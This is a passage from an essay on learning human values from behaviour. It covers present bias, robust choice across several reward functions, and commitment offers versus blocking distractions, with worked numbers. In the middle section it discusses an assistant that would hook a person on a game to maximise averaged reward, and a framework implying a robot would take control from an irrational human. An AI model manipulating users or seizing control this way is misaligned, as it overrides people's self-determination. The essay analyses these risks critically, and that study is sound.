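Armstrong and Mindermann proved that normative assumptions are necessary, but they hope that a few minimal ones about the planner and the reward function will be enough to learn the rest from data. They see a wide range of options between assuming that people are rational apart from noise, which is too strong, and assuming only simplicity, which is too weak. One option, which they call "a promising first try", is a flexible planner that starts from noisy rationality and then adapts to a biased person.

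On the optimistic view, each move can replace a demanding assumption with a weaker one that holds for more people and is easier to test. For example, fixing β at 1 is wrong for everyone with present bias. A designer who instead assumes only that a person's β is the same across a few tasks will be wrong about fewer people, and can check whether it is the same.

Critics argue that each move also makes value judgements harder to see. Armstrong and Mindermann also give support to this view. Because people judge rationality differently, the way someone divides behaviour into wants and mistakes reflects their cultural background, their personality and even how they were asked the question. People can at least dispute an explicit rule such as "treat smoking as a mistake". If the same judgement is spread over the weights of a network or the labels in a dataset, users may never learn that anyone made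 it.

The two views apply to different kinds of assumption. Moving a factual assumption is progress when the new version is easier to check, as when Ghosal and colleagues measured people's noise level where others had picked a convenient number. Moving a value judgement doesn't make it weaker or more testable and only changes who can see it, so it belongs where the people it affects can read it and object.

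Weaker assumptions are also not always easier to test. Anyone can test the strong assumption that people always choose the best action by looking for counterexamples in tasks with known goals. Starting a network from optimal weights assumes less, but nobody can say exactly what it assumes, because that depends on the details of training. A critic should be able to state a moved assumption in a sentence and describe a case that would count against it. If critics could do this before the move but not after, the system has become harder to correct, even if its predictions have improved.

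### Acting under several reward functions

An assistant does not always have to decide which account of a person is right. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, considers the case where several interpretations of a person tie for best but disagree. One possibility is to attribute to the person only what all of them agree on. Similarly, an assistant can keep every reward function that remains plausible, prefer actions that are acceptable under all of them, and ask the person when no such action is good enough.

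The designer first has to limit the set of reward functions, because no action is acceptable under every possible one. The principle of charity helps by ruling out degenerate accounts of human behaviour, such as one in which people minimise their own reward, and leaving those that reasonable people disagree about.

Many actions are then easy to approve. On both accounts, the person who delays wants to finish the task and dislikes the effort. Suppose the assistant collects the documents for a tax return, which reduces the effort of filing by 3 on any day. This helps the person whether they are procrastinating or enjoying the afternoon, so the assistant doesn't need to find out which.

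Averaging over the reward functions is riskier, as Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix on systems that can change the people they serve. Suppose leaving a person alone is worth 50 to them, and getting them hooked on a simple game is worth 48 by their ordinary preferences. The assistant assigns a 5% chance that a hooked person truly wants to play, in which case the result is worth 100. The average value of getting them hooked is 0.95 × 48 + 0.05 × 100 = 50.6, so an assistant that maximises the average will do it. An assistant that rejects any option worse than leaving the person alone under even one plausible reward function will not, because the game is worth only 48 by the person's ordinary preferences.

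This more cautious rule also has a hidden assumption, because it uses leaving the person alone as the baseline. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their framework has no natural default. Failing to make an irrational person rational also counts as a loss, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that best served human preferences would take control away from an irrational human. They acknowledge that the framework does not yet capture ideas such as mental integrity or self-determination. A designer who wants an assistant to respect those ideas has to add them, and making inaction the default is a simple way to do so.

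### Optional commitment or blocked distractions

We can apply the cautious rule to the task that costs 10 today or 12 tomorrow. The person may be present-biased, with a β of 0.7, and may or may not foresee the bias. Or they may be unbiased, and the task would really cost them 8.4 tomorrow. The assistant could block distracting websites and apps on the first day, which we assume always gets the person to do the task that day. Or, the day before, it could offer to hold the person to doing the task on the first day. Answering the offer costs the person 0.1.

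The table shows how much each person gains compared with being left alone, by the view they hold the day before.

| What the assistant does | Biased and foresees it | Biased and does not foresee it | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the task easier by 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Offers an optional commitment | 1.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Blocks distractions | 2 | 2 | −1.6 |

If the three kinds of people are equally common, blocking gains 0.8 on average and the offer about 0.57, so an assistant that maximised the average would block. But by this measure, blocking leaves the unbiased person 1.6 worse off, while the offer leaves no one more than 0.1 worse off, so an assistant that tolerates only trivial losses would make the offer. The person who does not foresee their bias then declines the commitment and misses out on the 2 they could have gained.

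Adding an off switch to the block does not solve the problem. On the day itself, the biased and the unbiased person both compare 10 with 8.4, so each would accept up to 1.6 worth of trouble to switch it off, and any obstacle that stops one will stop the other. They differ in what they wanted the day before, so the timing of the offer matters.

Even after accepting a commitment, the person would rather wait when the day comes, and judged by their preferences that day, the commitment leaves them 1.6 worse off. The commitment is still easier to defend than blocking, because the person knew about the conflict and chose which side to take. The assistant gives priority to the long-run self, but with the person's agreement and for a single task. If it asks again before each new task, the person need not repeat a bad decision.

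Asking for a forecast may help people who don't foresee their own bias. The day before, such a person will say they plan to do the task on the first day but then wait, whereas an unbiased person will correctly predict that they will wait. One missed forecast proves little, since a friend may have come to town, but a long run of them is evidence of bias that the person can inspect. The assistant could show them the record and repeat the offer. It could also hold people to their forecasts, which would help more procrastinators, but they would not have agreed to be bound by them.
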